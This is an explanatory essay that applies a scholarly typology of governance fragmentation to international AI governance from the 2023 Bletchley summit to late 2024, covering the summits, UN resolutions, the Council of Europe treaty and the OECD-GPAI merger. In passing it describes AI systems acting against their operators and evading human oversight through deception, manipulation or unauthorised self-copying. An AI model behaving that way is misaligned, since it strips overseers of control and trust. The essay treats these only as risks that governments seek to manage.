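# Has fragmentation in international AI governance since 2023 been synergistic or conflictive?

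## What fragmentation means and how its three types are told apart

International AI governance consists of the institutions, agreements and informal norms through which governments, companies and other organisations try to manage artificial intelligence across borders. It has no central institution comparable to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in trade. Since the autumn of 2023, governments have discussed the most advanced AI systems at a series of summits, in the Hiroshima Process of the G7 (a group of seven large industrial democracies), in a network of state testing institutes, in a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue at the United Nations, and in separate organisations led by China and the United States.

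Scholars of international relations call this condition fragmentation. They use the word as a description, not as the complaint it is in everyday use. *The Fragmentation of Global Governance Architectures* (Biermann, Pattberg and colleagues, 2009) distinguishes three types of fragmentation, synergistic, cooperative and conflictive, according to how the separate pieces relate to one another. The paper developed this scheme for environmental politics, and it needs some adjustment to fit AI.

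### Architectures and regime complexes

Biermann and colleagues define a governance architecture as the whole system of public and private institutions active in one issue area of world politics. It includes organisations, treaties, principles, norms and decision-making procedures. An architecture is larger than a regime, which usually means one distinct set of rules and procedures within it, and smaller than the international order, which covers every subject. Most architectures grow piece by piece, without anyone planning the whole.

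Fragmentation is the degree to which a governance architecture consists of separate parts that are not fully linked. If an architecture had no fragmentation, all relevant countries would be subject to the same rules, take part in the same decisions and agree on a core set of commitments. Biermann and colleagues thought such a case hard to find. Even the Convention on the Rights of the Child, with 193 parties when they wrote, lacked the United States and Somalia. Asking whether AI governance is fragmented is therefore not very useful, since the answer is always yes.

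The concept is also meant to be value-free. A fragmented architecture may perform better or worse than an integrated one, and Biermann and colleagues assess this separately, looking at speed, ambition, participation and equity. Zelli and van Asselt (2013), in *The Institutional Fragmentation of Global Environmental Governance*, also defend this neutrality. They criticise some neighbouring research because scholars who promoted the idea of many overlapping institutions tended to assume that such diversity works well. A later essay, *Institutional Fragmentation*, suggests that mixing analysis with preference in this way may have held back the development of theory.

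The related concept that matters most for AI is the regime complex. Raustiala and Victor's *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (2004) used the term for a set of partially overlapping, non-hierarchical institutions that govern one issue area. States create the agreements in different places, with different participants, and there is no accepted ranking to determine which rule prevails when two conflict. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a research agenda for the field, concluded that AI governance already fitted this description. By 2026 this was the standard description of AI governance, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026), a study of a new Chinese-led body.

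Calling something a regime complex does not establish which type of fragmentation it shows, or that its rules conflict. Fragmentation is a quality that a regime complex has to a greater or lesser degree. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Westerwinter (2022) note that researchers have widely associated regime complexes with a lack of hierarchy and with regulatory conflict, but argue that this is only one way such a complex may be organised.

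Raustiala and Victor expected certain behaviour in regime complexes, above all forum shopping, which means taking an issue to whichever institution is most likely to give the result one wants. How much of it occurs should depend on how hard it is to enter a forum, who else is a member and which other issues the forum links to the one in dispute. If no existing forum suits a powerful state, it can also found a new one. The study of WAICO calls this "competitive regime creation", a term the political scientists Morse and Keohane use for dissatisfied states building institutions to contest the incumbents' rules. Both practices require several forums, but a state that shops among forums with compatible norms does far less damage to the governance architecture than one that founds a rival to change the norms.

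### The three criteria

Biermann and colleagues distinguish their types of fragmentation by three criteria: how closely the bodies and their decision-making are tied together (institutional integration), whether the bodies' central principles are compatible (norm conflict), and which states back which bodies (actor constellation).

| Criterion | Synergistic | Cooperative | Conflictive |
|---|---|---|---|
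| Institutional integration | One core institution, with the others closely integrated | Core institutions, with others loosely linked to them | Different institutions, largely unrelated |
| Norm conflict | The institutions' core norms form an integrated whole | Core norms do not conflict | Core norms conflict |
| Actor constellation | All relevant actors support the same institutions | Some actors stay outside the main institutions but keep cooperating | Major actors support different institutions |
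| Main example | Ozone treaties | Climate governance around 2009 | Plant genetic resources |

The definitions that accompany this scheme are stricter than the table for synergistic fragmentation and looser for the middle type. Synergistic fragmentation requires a core institution that includes almost all countries and supplies effective and detailed general principles that regulate policy in the other arrangements. Good relations among several medium-sized clubs do not meet that standard.

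The criteria for cooperative fragmentation are much easier to meet. The institutions may be loosely integrated, the relationship between their norms may be ambiguous, the core body may lack an important country, or all three may be true. The case is still cooperative if there is enough integration overall to prevent open conflict between the institutions. In a conflictive architecture, the institutions are hardly connected, their principles and rules conflict, and they have different memberships or depend on coalitions of states that accept or even promote the conflict.

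The question "synergistic or conflictive?" is therefore incomplete, because it omits the middle of the scale, where many real cases lie. Evidence that AI forums get along reasonably well counts against the conflictive type, but it does not establish the near-universal core with detailed principles that the synergistic type requires. The absence of such a core also does not show that the forums are in conflict.

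### Ozone, climate and plant genes

The ozone treaties are the model of synergistic fragmentation. The 1985 Vienna Convention and its 1987 Montreal Protocol control substances that destroy the ozone layer. Four amendments, agreed in London (1990), Copenhagen (1992), Montreal (1997) and Beijing (1999), each added new substances. Governments must ratify each amendment separately, and only those that have done so can take part in decisions under it. Biermann and colleagues compare the result to five concentric circles, with the protocol as the widest. The system is fragmented because countries have different obligations. But the convention and the protocol govern the amendments in every important respect, and no significant institution dealt with ozone outside them.

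Ozone is a synergistic case because of its treaties' broad membership, which states had to bargain for after the protocol was written. The richer countries negotiated the protocol quickly, and major developing countries at first declined to join. Of the 13 developing countries whose consumption of the controlled chlorofluorocarbons seemed to be rising most sharply in 1987, only Mexico, Nigeria and Venezuela had joined after two years. China and India agreed to ratify only after substantial changes to the treaty's basic structure.

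Climate governance is the more instructive precedent for AI because it had elements of all three types at once. Its core was synergistic because almost every nation had ratified the 1992 UN climate convention, which sets a common objective and principles such as common but differentiated responsibilities, and has a sizeable secretariat. The rest was less unified. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set emission limits for industrialised countries only, the United States belonged to the convention but not to the protocol, and negotiations ran on separate tracks. Other initiatives had started outside the UN, including the European Union's emissions trading scheme and partnerships on methane, hydrogen and carbon storage. Most acknowledged the UN process, but many had no mechanism to ensure their work was compatible with it.

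There were signs of conflict as well. The US-backed Asia-Pacific Partnership of 2005 departed from key features of the UN regime, including the distinction between industrialised and developing countries. In 2007 the United States launched a separate process for 17 of the world's largest economies, and that year the European Union threatened to boycott the next session of that process unless the UN talks produced a result. Biermann and colleagues argue that states created these rivals intentionally because they disliked the existing UN regime.

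Even so, they judged the architecture as a whole to be cooperative, which sets a fairly high bar for the conflictive label. A superpower had rejected the main protocol and sponsored alternatives with partly different norms, but this was not enough because it remained inside the convention and most initiatives still recognised the UN talks. Anyone who calls AI governance conflictive because one great power refused to sign something needs to explain why this precedent doesn't apply.

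The conflictive example concerns access to plant genetic resources, such as seeds and wild plants with useful genes, and the sharing of profits from them. The Convention on Biological Diversity reaffirms the sovereign rights of states over biological resources. TRIPS, the WTO's agreement on intellectual property, strengthens and harmonises private rights such as patents. Negotiators worked on the two partly in parallel, amid intense conflict between developing and industrialised countries. The convention's rules on access and profit-sharing were abstract and imprecise, and the United States did not ratify it. States then carried the dispute into further agreements. Some bilateral deals endorsed the convention, while others, between industrialised and developing countries, went beyond TRIPS requirements. Biermann and colleagues cite a description of this treaty-making as a virtual "arms race".

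Raustiala and Victor had studied the same field five years earlier and gave a less bleak account. They counted five international regimes, including the convention and TRIPS, and found that by the late 1990s a broad consensus had formed that genetic resources are property and no longer the common heritage of mankind. States still disagreed strongly over who should receive the benefits. So the architecture looks conflictive if the core norm is the division of benefits, but rather less so if it is ownership. The scheme has no rule for deciding which norms are core, so the analyst's choice can change the result.

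The types can coexist in one architecture, and an architecture can shift from one type to another over time, as Biermann and colleagues acknowledge. They present the three as ideal types with blurred boundaries. Because the type can change, any judgement about AI governance needs to state the date it applies to.

### What later research made of the typology

A decade later, Biermann, van Driel and colleagues reviewed how researchers had used these ideas in *Governance Fragmentation*. They started with 6,831 social science articles from 2009 to 2018 that mentioned fragmentation and narrowed them to 242 on global and transnational governance. They analysed 55 case studies that drew on the 2009 framework, eight of which they list as explicitly using the three types. Cooperative and conflictive cases were plentiful, but synergistic ones seemed "rather exceptional". Their main example of synergy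 is the Nagoya Protocol, which sits under the Convention on Biological Diversity, serves its objectives and shares its secretariat and funding channels. If near-universal treaties seldom reach synergy, it would be surprising if young AI forums did so within three years.

Institutions for forest governance looked synergistic where norms were vague, as with sustainability, and more conflictive where norms were concrete, as with the role of civil society in achieving it. AI declarations are full of similarly vague words, such as "safe" and "trustworthy", and agreement on them is weak evidence of synergy. A fair test has to examine what particular actors are expected to do under the texts.

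According to the review, many studies use the term fragmentation without criteria clear enough for another researcher to apply, and most rest on qualitative judgement. Very few try to quantify fragmentation or compare it across architectures. Network analysis, which maps the links between institutions, is a promising alternative. Kim (2013) used it and found that multilateral environmental agreements had organised themselves into an interlocking system and become less fragmented over time, and recommended against assuming fragmentation in advance. But such a map records only whether a link exists. It cannot easily show whether two linked institutions have opposing aims, which is central to the difference between cooperative and conflictive fragmentation. Counting cross-references between AI forums will therefore help with the first criterion but hardly at all with the second.

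### Frontier risk, gaps and contradictions

Identifying the type of fragmentation does not show whether a governance architecture handles the problem it exists for. The hardest problem for international AI governance is frontier risk, the risk of severe or catastrophic harm from the most capable general-purpose AI models. The harm could come from misuse, such as someone using a model to help build a biological weapon; from malfunction, such as a model failing in a system on which many lives depend; or from loss of control, when an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. AI governance also covers biased hiring software and copyright disputes, but these are not frontier risks.

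A gap exists when no international forum performs a task needed to manage frontier risk, or when none covers a key actor. Discussing a task does not count as performing it. The idea has a precedent in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), which applied the fragmentation literature to AI before most of today's forums existed. It recommended monitoring whether the regime complex organises itself to fill governance gaps, and whether its parts undermine or contradict each other. It listed AI-enabled cyber warfare and high-level machine intelligence (roughly, machines that could do most human work) among the problems that international law does not clearly cover.

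Contradiction needs two definitions, because lawyers disagree about what counts as a conflict of norms. Koskenniemi (2006) gives the fullest treatment in *Fragmentation of International Law*, a study he completed as chairman of a study group of the International Law Commission, the UN body that works on codifying international law. He begins with a strict definition, under which two rules conflict if a party can comply with one only by failing to comply with the other. He then describes looser definitions. One treaty may frustrate the goals of another even if a state could obey both to the letter, and trade law and environmental law, which come from different kinds of policy, can conflict in this way. Koskenniemi himself adopts a wide definition, under which two rules or principles conflict if they suggest different ways of dealing with a problem. He argues that applying law always involves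 interpretation, so a purely logical test would miss much of what lawyers argue about.

A strict contradiction is a pair of rules that one actor cannot obey at the same time. This would happen if one code required developers to publish the full results of their safety tests and another forbade it. A broad contradiction is a pair of norms or policies that an actor can obey together but whose aims undermine each other. If one forum urged developers to hold back dangerous models while another urged states to spread the most capable models as widely as possible, a company might find a way to satisfy both, but each effort would undo part of the other. Broad contradictions are more likely in AI governance, where most texts are general.

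Under Koskenniemi's broad definition, almost any difference of emphasis would count as a conflict, yet two forums that favour different remedies for the same danger may complement each other. Two aims therefore contradict each other in the broad sense only if pursuing one makes the other harder to achieve.

### Applying the scheme to AI

The first difficulty is deciding where to draw the boundary of the issue area. Biermann and colleagues warned that the larger the scale of the problem, the higher the degree of fragmentation is likely to be. Zelli and van Asselt illustrate this with an onion-shaped diagram of climate governance, in which the inner layers hold institutions devoted mainly to climate and the outer layers add institutions from other domains. In AI governance, *High vs. Low AGI* (2025), a paper on artificial general intelligence, divides the field into commercial AI, which standards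 bodies and regulators govern in overlapping ways, as in a regime complex, and strategic AI, where states compete through such means as export controls on chips and drives for self-sufficiency. It argues that the regime-complex framework fits commercial AI reasonably well but does not fit strategic AI at all. The division is too clean, since a bank and an army can use the same general-purpose model. But the paper shows how an analyst could find fragmentation either synergistic or conflictive depending on where they draw the boundary.

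Some writers use "fragmentation" to mean differences between domestic laws. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It*, for example, is about the incompatible AI rules of the European Union, China, individual US states and dozens of other countries. These differences can seriously burden companies, but we can't learn much from them about how international institutions relate to each other.

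A workable definition of the issue area is the international forums in which governments deal with advanced AI, with frontier risk assessed separately as a narrower area within it. National laws and export controls fall outside the architecture, but they count as evidence when they show which institutions a state really supports or when they defeat an aim that the state has endorsed abroad. A forum should be included if it deals with advanced AI, even if it presents itself as a development or trade initiative. Koskenniemi argues similarly that labels such as "trade law" and "environmental law" describe a treaty from the viewpoint of some interest, and that two rules address the same subject whenever parties can invoke both in the same matter.

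The second difficulty is that most international AI norms are declarations and voluntary codes, which are not binding, although treaties exist, notably the Council of Europe's convention on AI. The environmental cases relied heavily on ratification, which publicly shows who has accepted what. On a narrow legal reading, voluntary norms cannot conflict at all, even if they give opposite instructions. The International Law Commission's *Fragmentation of International Law* (2006), the short set of conclusions that accompanied Koskenniemi's study, describes conflict as a situation in which two valid and applicable norms point to incompatible decisions, and explains in a footnote that "applicable" means having binding force for those concerned.

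That would be an odd result for a study of politics, because states put effort into wording texts that bind nobody. Non-binding commitments therefore count as norms, and the tests for strict and broad contradiction apply to them as they do to treaties, with a note of whether anything is binding. A refusal to sign is by itself evidence about actor constellation, because it shows that a state withholds support from a forum. It is evidence of norm conflict only if the state also puts forward a contrary principle.

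Third, there is no agreement on which body is the core. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) reports a 2021 analysis in which the young AI regime centred on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, which anchored its norms. The study of WAICO reports that in 2025 researchers coded more than a hundred institutions and found no hierarchy, a concentration in Europe and only a weak division of labour. Both findings may be right, because an organisation can influence the language others use without having any authority over them.

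It is therefore safer to test each candidate for the core against both halves of the 2009 definition than to assume in advance which one is the core. A core must include almost every country and have detailed principles that guide the other forums, so a body with only a few dozen members fails even if its principles are detailed. If no candidate passes, the fragmentation is not synergistic, and the choice between the other two types depends on whether the forums have working links, whether their core norms conflict, and whether the states outside a given forum still cooperate with it. In that last test, it matters more if a forum loses the United States or China, which produce nearly all of the most capable models, than if it loses a country with no frontier developer.

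The criteria may indicate different types of fragmentation, as they did for climate. Biermann and colleagues gave no formula for combining them. They named the type that best fitted the whole and then said which parts did not fit. The evidence on AI is too uneven to justify claiming more precision than they did.

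## From Bletchley to the end of 2024: many new forums with overlapping members

Before the autumn of 2023, most international agreement on AI rested on two non-binding texts. The OECD adopted its AI principles in 2019, and the G20, a group of large economies that includes China, India and Russia, drew on them for its own principles the same year. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in November 2021 with the support of nearly every state. The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which a group of governments founded in 2020, supported applied research, and the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, had begun to negotiate an AI treaty. None of these bodies focused mainly on risks from the most advanced AI models.

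### Three initiatives in two weeks

China moved first when President Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative at the Belt and Road Forum, a meeting of China's infrastructure partners held on 17 and 18 October 2023. In *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, China's ambassador to the UN asked the Secretary-General to circulate the text as a General Assembly document (Zhang, 2023). China had written the text alone, but within a week was addressing it to all UN members.

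The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) combines safety provisions that few Western governments would reject with objections to American policy. It supports a risk-based testing and assessment system, asks developers to always keep AI under human control, and calls on states to prevent misuse by terrorists and organised criminals. It also asserts that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, and opposes technological monopolies, unilateral coercive measures and "exclusive groups" that obstruct others. These objections are fairly clearly aimed at the United States, though the initiative doesn't name it. Washington had restricted exports of advanced chips to China a year earlier and tightened the restrictions on the day the forum opened. The initiative also supports talks within the UN on a new international institution to govern AI.

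On 26 October UN Secretary-General António Guterres launched a High-level Advisory Body on AI. The UN chose its 39 members, who came from 33 countries, from more than 2,000 nominations for a 12-month term (United Nations, *Governing AI for Humanity*). They served in a personal capacity, so the body could not speak for any state, although some members held government office, such as the AI minister of the United Arab Emirates (United Nations, *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members*, 2023).

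The body's mandate was an early attempt to connect the separate efforts. In remarks published by the United Nations as *Stressing Artificial Intelligence Could Power Extraordinary Progress for Humanity*, Guterres asked it to consider how to link existing AI governance initiatives and to feed its recommendations into negotiations on the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement planned for September 2024. The harms he listed included disinformation, bias, surveillance and fraud. He set aside "doomsday scenarios", so frontier risk had at most a small place in the task he described.

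The United Kingdom's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November focused on the risks of frontier AI. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day, and some narrow systems that could cause harm. It attributes the risks to intentional misuse and unintended problems of control, and emphasises those in cybersecurity and biotechnology. The signatories recognised that the most significant capabilities of these models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

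They promised much less than this language might suggest. Their agenda was to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop "respective" national policies, which could differ according to circumstances and law. The declaration says developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but only encourages them to be open about their plans. No government promised to stop or license anything. The declaration refers four times to cooperation through "existing international fora" but does not name any or give them a task.

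Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. The countries included the United States, China, India, Brazil, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. New Zealand joined in October 2024. Russia and most of Africa, Latin America and South-East Asia were absent.

The UK government (2023) emphasised in a press release that Britain had brought the leading AI nations, including the United States and China, together for the first time. This was partly self-promotion, but it mattered that both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration. A statement about catastrophic harm signed by only one of them would have left out a large part of the industry it concerned. Signing also settled one possible conflict of norms, because both powers accepted in writing that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, including by accident. China had also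 joined a Western-convened meeting two weeks after denouncing exclusive groups. However, neither country had to change its conduct to sign, so the declaration does not establish that they agreed on what to do about the danger.

### The smaller meeting on the second day

On the summit's second day, a smaller group of governments reached a different agreement. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that ten countries, the EU and a group of AI companies agreed to collaborate on testing the next generation of models before and after release. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China did not take part. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI.

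This statement had more practical content than the declaration. Governments accepted a role in ensuring that outsiders evaluate frontier models developed in their countries. They planned to work towards shared testing methods and, when it was safe, to share results with other countries where the models would be deployed. Britain announced an AI Safety Institute to carry out such tests. The text also refers to working with governments that have "aligned interests and relevant capabilities". China had the capabilities, so the condition that could exclude it was "aligned interests".

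China helped to describe the problem, but a group without China planned the testing. This exclusion was deliberate. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, notes that the hosts of the first two summits invited China only to the ministerial meetings. Governments had reasons to exclude China from the testing, since tests for weapons-related capabilities touch on national security and companies would hesitate to give a rival state early access to their models.

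Implementation was uneven even inside the smaller group. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of four major developers had not yet given the British institute the pre-release access they had agreed to. The problem here was company compliance with a voluntary promise, and it would have been a problem with a single forum too.

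Participants had also raised stronger measures, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Some suggested that governments might in certain circumstances presume a model dangerous until its developer had shown it to be safe, which would create "gates" before deployment. Others wanted state testing early in training runs, or a legal footing for voluntary commitments. The participants left these ideas for later summits. They also debated open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, without reaching a position. China's initiative, by contrast, called for making AI technologies available to the public under open-source terms. This might have counted as a broad contradiction if the summits had favoured restricting the release of dangerous models, but there was no such norm in 2023.

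### What companies and ministers agreed in Seoul

South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Its most specific result was a set of company promises, the text of which is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), part of a database of AI policy documents. Sixteen companies made them at the summit:

- nine from the United States: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI
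- two from South Korea: Naver and Samsung Electronics
- two from the United Arab Emirates: G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute
- one each from Canada (Cohere), France (Mistral AI) and China (Zhipu AI).

The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that more organisations had joined by February 2025.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework would set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless the company adequately reduced them. The company would assess its models against these thresholds, including before deployment and, where appropriate, during training. It would explain which safeguards would keep the risks below the thresholds and what it would do if a model reached them. If no safeguards could keep the risks below the thresholds, it promised "not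 to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

This is a conditional promise to halt, and it went further than anything governments had agreed. However, the company sets the threshold, assesses the model against it and judges whether the safeguards are good enough. It takes advice from its home government "as appropriate". It can change its approach if it explains the change publicly, and can withhold details that are commercially sensitive or would increase risk. No international body was assigned to compare the frameworks or decide whether a company had crossed its own threshold. In *The AI Governance Arms Race*, an article for the think tank Carnegie Europe, Csernatoni (2024) credits the commitments with aiming at transparency but objects that the summit did not produce a binding agreement to pause high-risk development.

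Ministers addressed part of this weakness the next day. In their statement, which the Australian government reproduces in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), they planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which frontier risks would be severe without mitigation, and hoped to have proposals ready before the French summit. They also described the dangers more specifically than the Bletchley signatories had, warning that a model might give meaningful help to non-state actors seeking chemical or biological weapons, or might evade human oversight through deception, manipulation or copying itself without permission.

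Ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative agreed to this. China did not. The Japanese Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024) lists it among the governments at the ministers' sessions, and MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reports that it was present but not part of the agreement. Brazil and Ireland, which had joined the Bletchley Declaration, are also missing from the list of those that agreed, though the EU's agreement partly makes up for Ireland's absence. Mexico and New Zealand agreed, although they had not joined the Bletchley Declaration.

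China was not among the governments at Seoul that planned to define shared thresholds. It offered no rival account of severe risk there, so its absence is evidence about the actor constellation, not about norm conflict. The absence still created a practical problem, because the company commitments rely on home governments for advice and oversight, and Zhipu is a Chinese company.

The leaders' meeting in Seoul was narrower again, with only the ten countries and the EU that had agreed to the testing plan at Bletchley. Their declaration refers to protecting democratic values, which China would have found hard to sign, and in an annex they state their intention to build a network of testing institutes. They also added "innovation" and "inclusivity" to safety as goals of the summit series. CSIS sees some merit in the criticism that this broader agenda diluted what had distinguished the first summit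 from many other AI meetings, but it also brought the summits closer to what most UN members wanted to discuss.

### Two resolutions at the General Assembly

By then the United States had already brought a resolution on AI to the UN. It did so after complaints that earlier agreements had left out developing countries (Data Center Knowledge, *United Nations adopts U.S.-led resolution to safely develop AI*). The General Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus on 21 March 2024. It had 123 co-sponsors, including China (Lederer, 2024, *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution*).

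The United States had to work to win China's support. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reports that the US ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, had been seeking it since December, and that American diplomats accepted comments and changes from 120 countries. Developing countries obtained new language on threats to jobs and on electricity and broadband as conditions for fair access to AI.

The resolution, which AGORA's *UNGA Resolution A/78/L.49* (2024) reproduces, calls for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems outside the military domain and makes sustainable development their main purpose. It encourages testing before deployment and safeguards that work together across national systems. It also aims to "prevent the fragmentation" of AI governance. But it is vaguer on frontier risk than the Bletchley Declaration. It mentions accidents and "compound threats from malicious actors" but has no equivalent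 of the declaration's phrase about catastrophic harm. Support for the resolution is therefore weak evidence that 123 governments shared the Bletchley signatories' concerns.

On 1 July the Assembly adopted a Chinese-led resolution on AI capacity-building, again by consensus. Capacity-building means helping developing countries acquire the skills, infrastructure and technology to use AI and take part in governing it. *China-led resolution on artificial intelligence passes in United Nations General Assembly* (Razdan) reports that the resolution had more than 140 co-sponsors, including the United States.

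The two coalitions began with mostly different members, although their final lists of sponsors are almost the same. The American draft of the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* first listed 55 states, including most US allies in Europe and Asia. The Chinese draft of the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) first listed 28, including Cuba, Iran, Pakistan and Venezuela. Only Equatorial Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Zambia appear on both initial lists. Each great power first gathered its own partners and then accepted the other's text. This pattern fits cooperative fragmentation well, because the coalitions were separate but neither used its resolution to defeat the other.

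The texts are also compatible. In the final Chinese-led resolution, the UN General Assembly reaffirms the American one and repeats its standard of safe, secure and trustworthy systems. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, described the two as complementary and the American one as more general. The Chinese-led resolution notes both the benefits and the risks of open-source models, a more cautious position than China took in its 2023 initiative. *UN Adopts China's Resolution on AI Cooperation* (Li, 2024), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, presents the resolution as embodying the initiative's core principles. The resolution does share the initiative's emphasis on equal opportunity, but it omits the attack on exclusive groups. It also supports a central role for the UN in "international development cooperation", a much older idea, rather than a new institution to govern AI.

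The disagreement appeared outside the resolution's text when Fu, on the day of the vote, criticised an American proposal to restrict investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. Lederer quotes him as warning that it would "divide the world" over standards and rules. Fu contrasted the proposal with the call for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" in the resolution, which the United States had just co-sponsored. The American position was arguably consistent, since a government can support AI capacity in poor countries and still deny advanced technology to a military rival. But restrictions on investment and chips make open access for everyone harder to achieve, and limiting China's access is their purpose. This was the clearest broad contradiction of the period, and it was between a national policy and a shared norm rather than between two forums.

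### The treaty, the merger and the compact

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature on 5 September 2024, was the first binding international treaty on the subject. It covers the whole life cycle of AI systems that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Its rules apply directly to public authorities and companies acting for them. For the rest of the private sector, each state may either apply the convention's obligations or take other appropriate measures.

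The convention has large exemptions. It does not apply to national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, though these must still respect international law and democratic institutions. It also mostly excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could affect rights. The treaty therefore does little about frontier risk, because some of the most dangerous capabilities could appear during development or in military use.

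The first signatories were the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel, Norway, Iceland, Andorra, Georgia, Moldova and San Marino. Several other countries from outside Europe, including Canada, Japan and Mexico, had joined the negotiations, but China had not. Csernatoni regards the convention as one of the first formal alignments of the United States and the EU on AI regulation, but notes that its obligations are vague and that it lacks a strong system for reporting and enforcement. It had not entered into force by the end of 2024, so its obligations were not yet legally binding.

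In July 2024, GPAI and OECD members merged their AI work in an integrated partnership under the OECD, which ended much of GPAI's separate existence. The OECD already hosted GPAI's secretariat. The partnership had 44 member countries, including India, Brazil, Argentina, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore, which are not in the OECD. This was the only clear merger of two forums in the period. It reduced duplication between bodies whose members already mostly agreed, but it did not bring in China, which belonged to neither.

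In September 2024, UN members adopted the *Global Digital Compact* at the Summit of the Future. It is non-binding and covers digital policy in general, with AI governance as the last of its five objectives. ITU's *Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity* lists the compact's commitments on AI, which are to assess where AI is going, make different governance approaches compatible, build capacity in developing countries, and promote transparency and human oversight. States also agreed to create a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI governance within the UN, but neither existed at the end of 2024.

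### Citations, members and tasks

Most of the new forums acknowledged one another. The Bletchley chair's summary lists work at the OECD, GPAI, the G20, UNESCO, the Council of Europe and the UN advisory body, and even includes China's initiative. Participants expected the G7's Hiroshima principles and code of conduct for AI developers to become a baseline for frontier companies. These references show that diplomats knew about the other forums and did not want to appear to compete with them. A division of labour between the forums would be stronger evidence of integration, but there was much less of that.

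| Forums | References in the texts | Shared members | Tasks assigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summits and G7 | Bletchley's chair welcomed the Hiroshima code; Seoul leaders agreed to support its use | All G7 countries attended both summits | Support for the code, with no division of labour |
| Summits and UN | Seoul leaders welcomed the March resolution; its preamble cites only UN work | All countries at the summits are UN members | None |
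| US-led and China-led resolutions | The second reaffirms the first | Both powers co-sponsored both texts | The Secretary-General to report on developing countries' needs |
| UN advisory body and Global Digital Compact | Guterres linked them from the start | Experts on the body, governments in the compact | The body to supply recommendations for the negotiations |
| OECD and GPAI | Seoul leaders still listed them separately | Large overlap | Merged in July 2024 |
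| Council of Europe and summits | Both summits' texts refer to its work | The US, UK and EU, among others | None |
| China's initiative and summits | Bletchley's chair mentioned it; Seoul leaders did not | China, at Bletchley only | None |

Nearly all the assigned tasks were within the UN, or between the OECD and a body it already hosted. The summits and the UN were connected only by a general hope that they would complement each other and by one person, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist whom Britain chose to lead a scientific report on frontier AI and who was also a member of a UN scientific advisory board.

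Membership overlapped heavily, but mainly among rich countries. In its final report of September 2024, the United Nations advisory body compared seven prominent initiatives from outside the UN: the OECD and G20 principles, the drafting of the Council of Europe convention, a GPAI declaration, a G7 statement, the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul ministerial statement. Seven countries were party to all of them and 118 to none. According to a presentation on the report at UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, another 21 countries were party to only one initiative and 23 to two, and the 118 countries party to none included nine of the 60 leading AI nations.

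The seven countries that were party to every text in the sample are the members of the G7. No other country could have been, because the sample includes a G7 statement. As a footnote in Digital Watch's *Governing AI for Humanity* explains, the sample also excludes the UNESCO recommendation and both General Assembly resolutions, which have the widest support. The number of non-participants is more informative, since most states took no part in any forum that dealt with frontier risk. China was party to two of the seven texts, the G20 principles and the Bletchley Declaration.

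Observers drew different lessons from this. According to IISD's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity*, the advisory body urged the UN to lay the foundations of an inclusive but "distributed" architecture, not to create one central authority. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* is more positive about the existing diversity and considers consolidation premature, because governing a technology that changes this quickly requires many kinds of expertise and fast adaptation. Csernatoni instead sees a "regulatory arms race" in which governments and institutions compete to set the rules, and recommends that each body find a niche and that formal mechanisms coordinate them. The recommendation is persuasive, because the evidence above contains few such mechanisms. The evidence for an arms race is weaker, since the forums duplicated one another's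 general principles but seldom tried to displace them.

### The three criteria in December 2024

Institutional integration was too loose for the fragmentation to be synergistic, because no forum met both parts of the test for a core institution. The UN had the members, but its resolutions offered little detail on frontier risk. The G7 and the Seoul ministers produced more detailed texts but had far fewer members. The OECD influenced the wording of other texts but had no authority over them.

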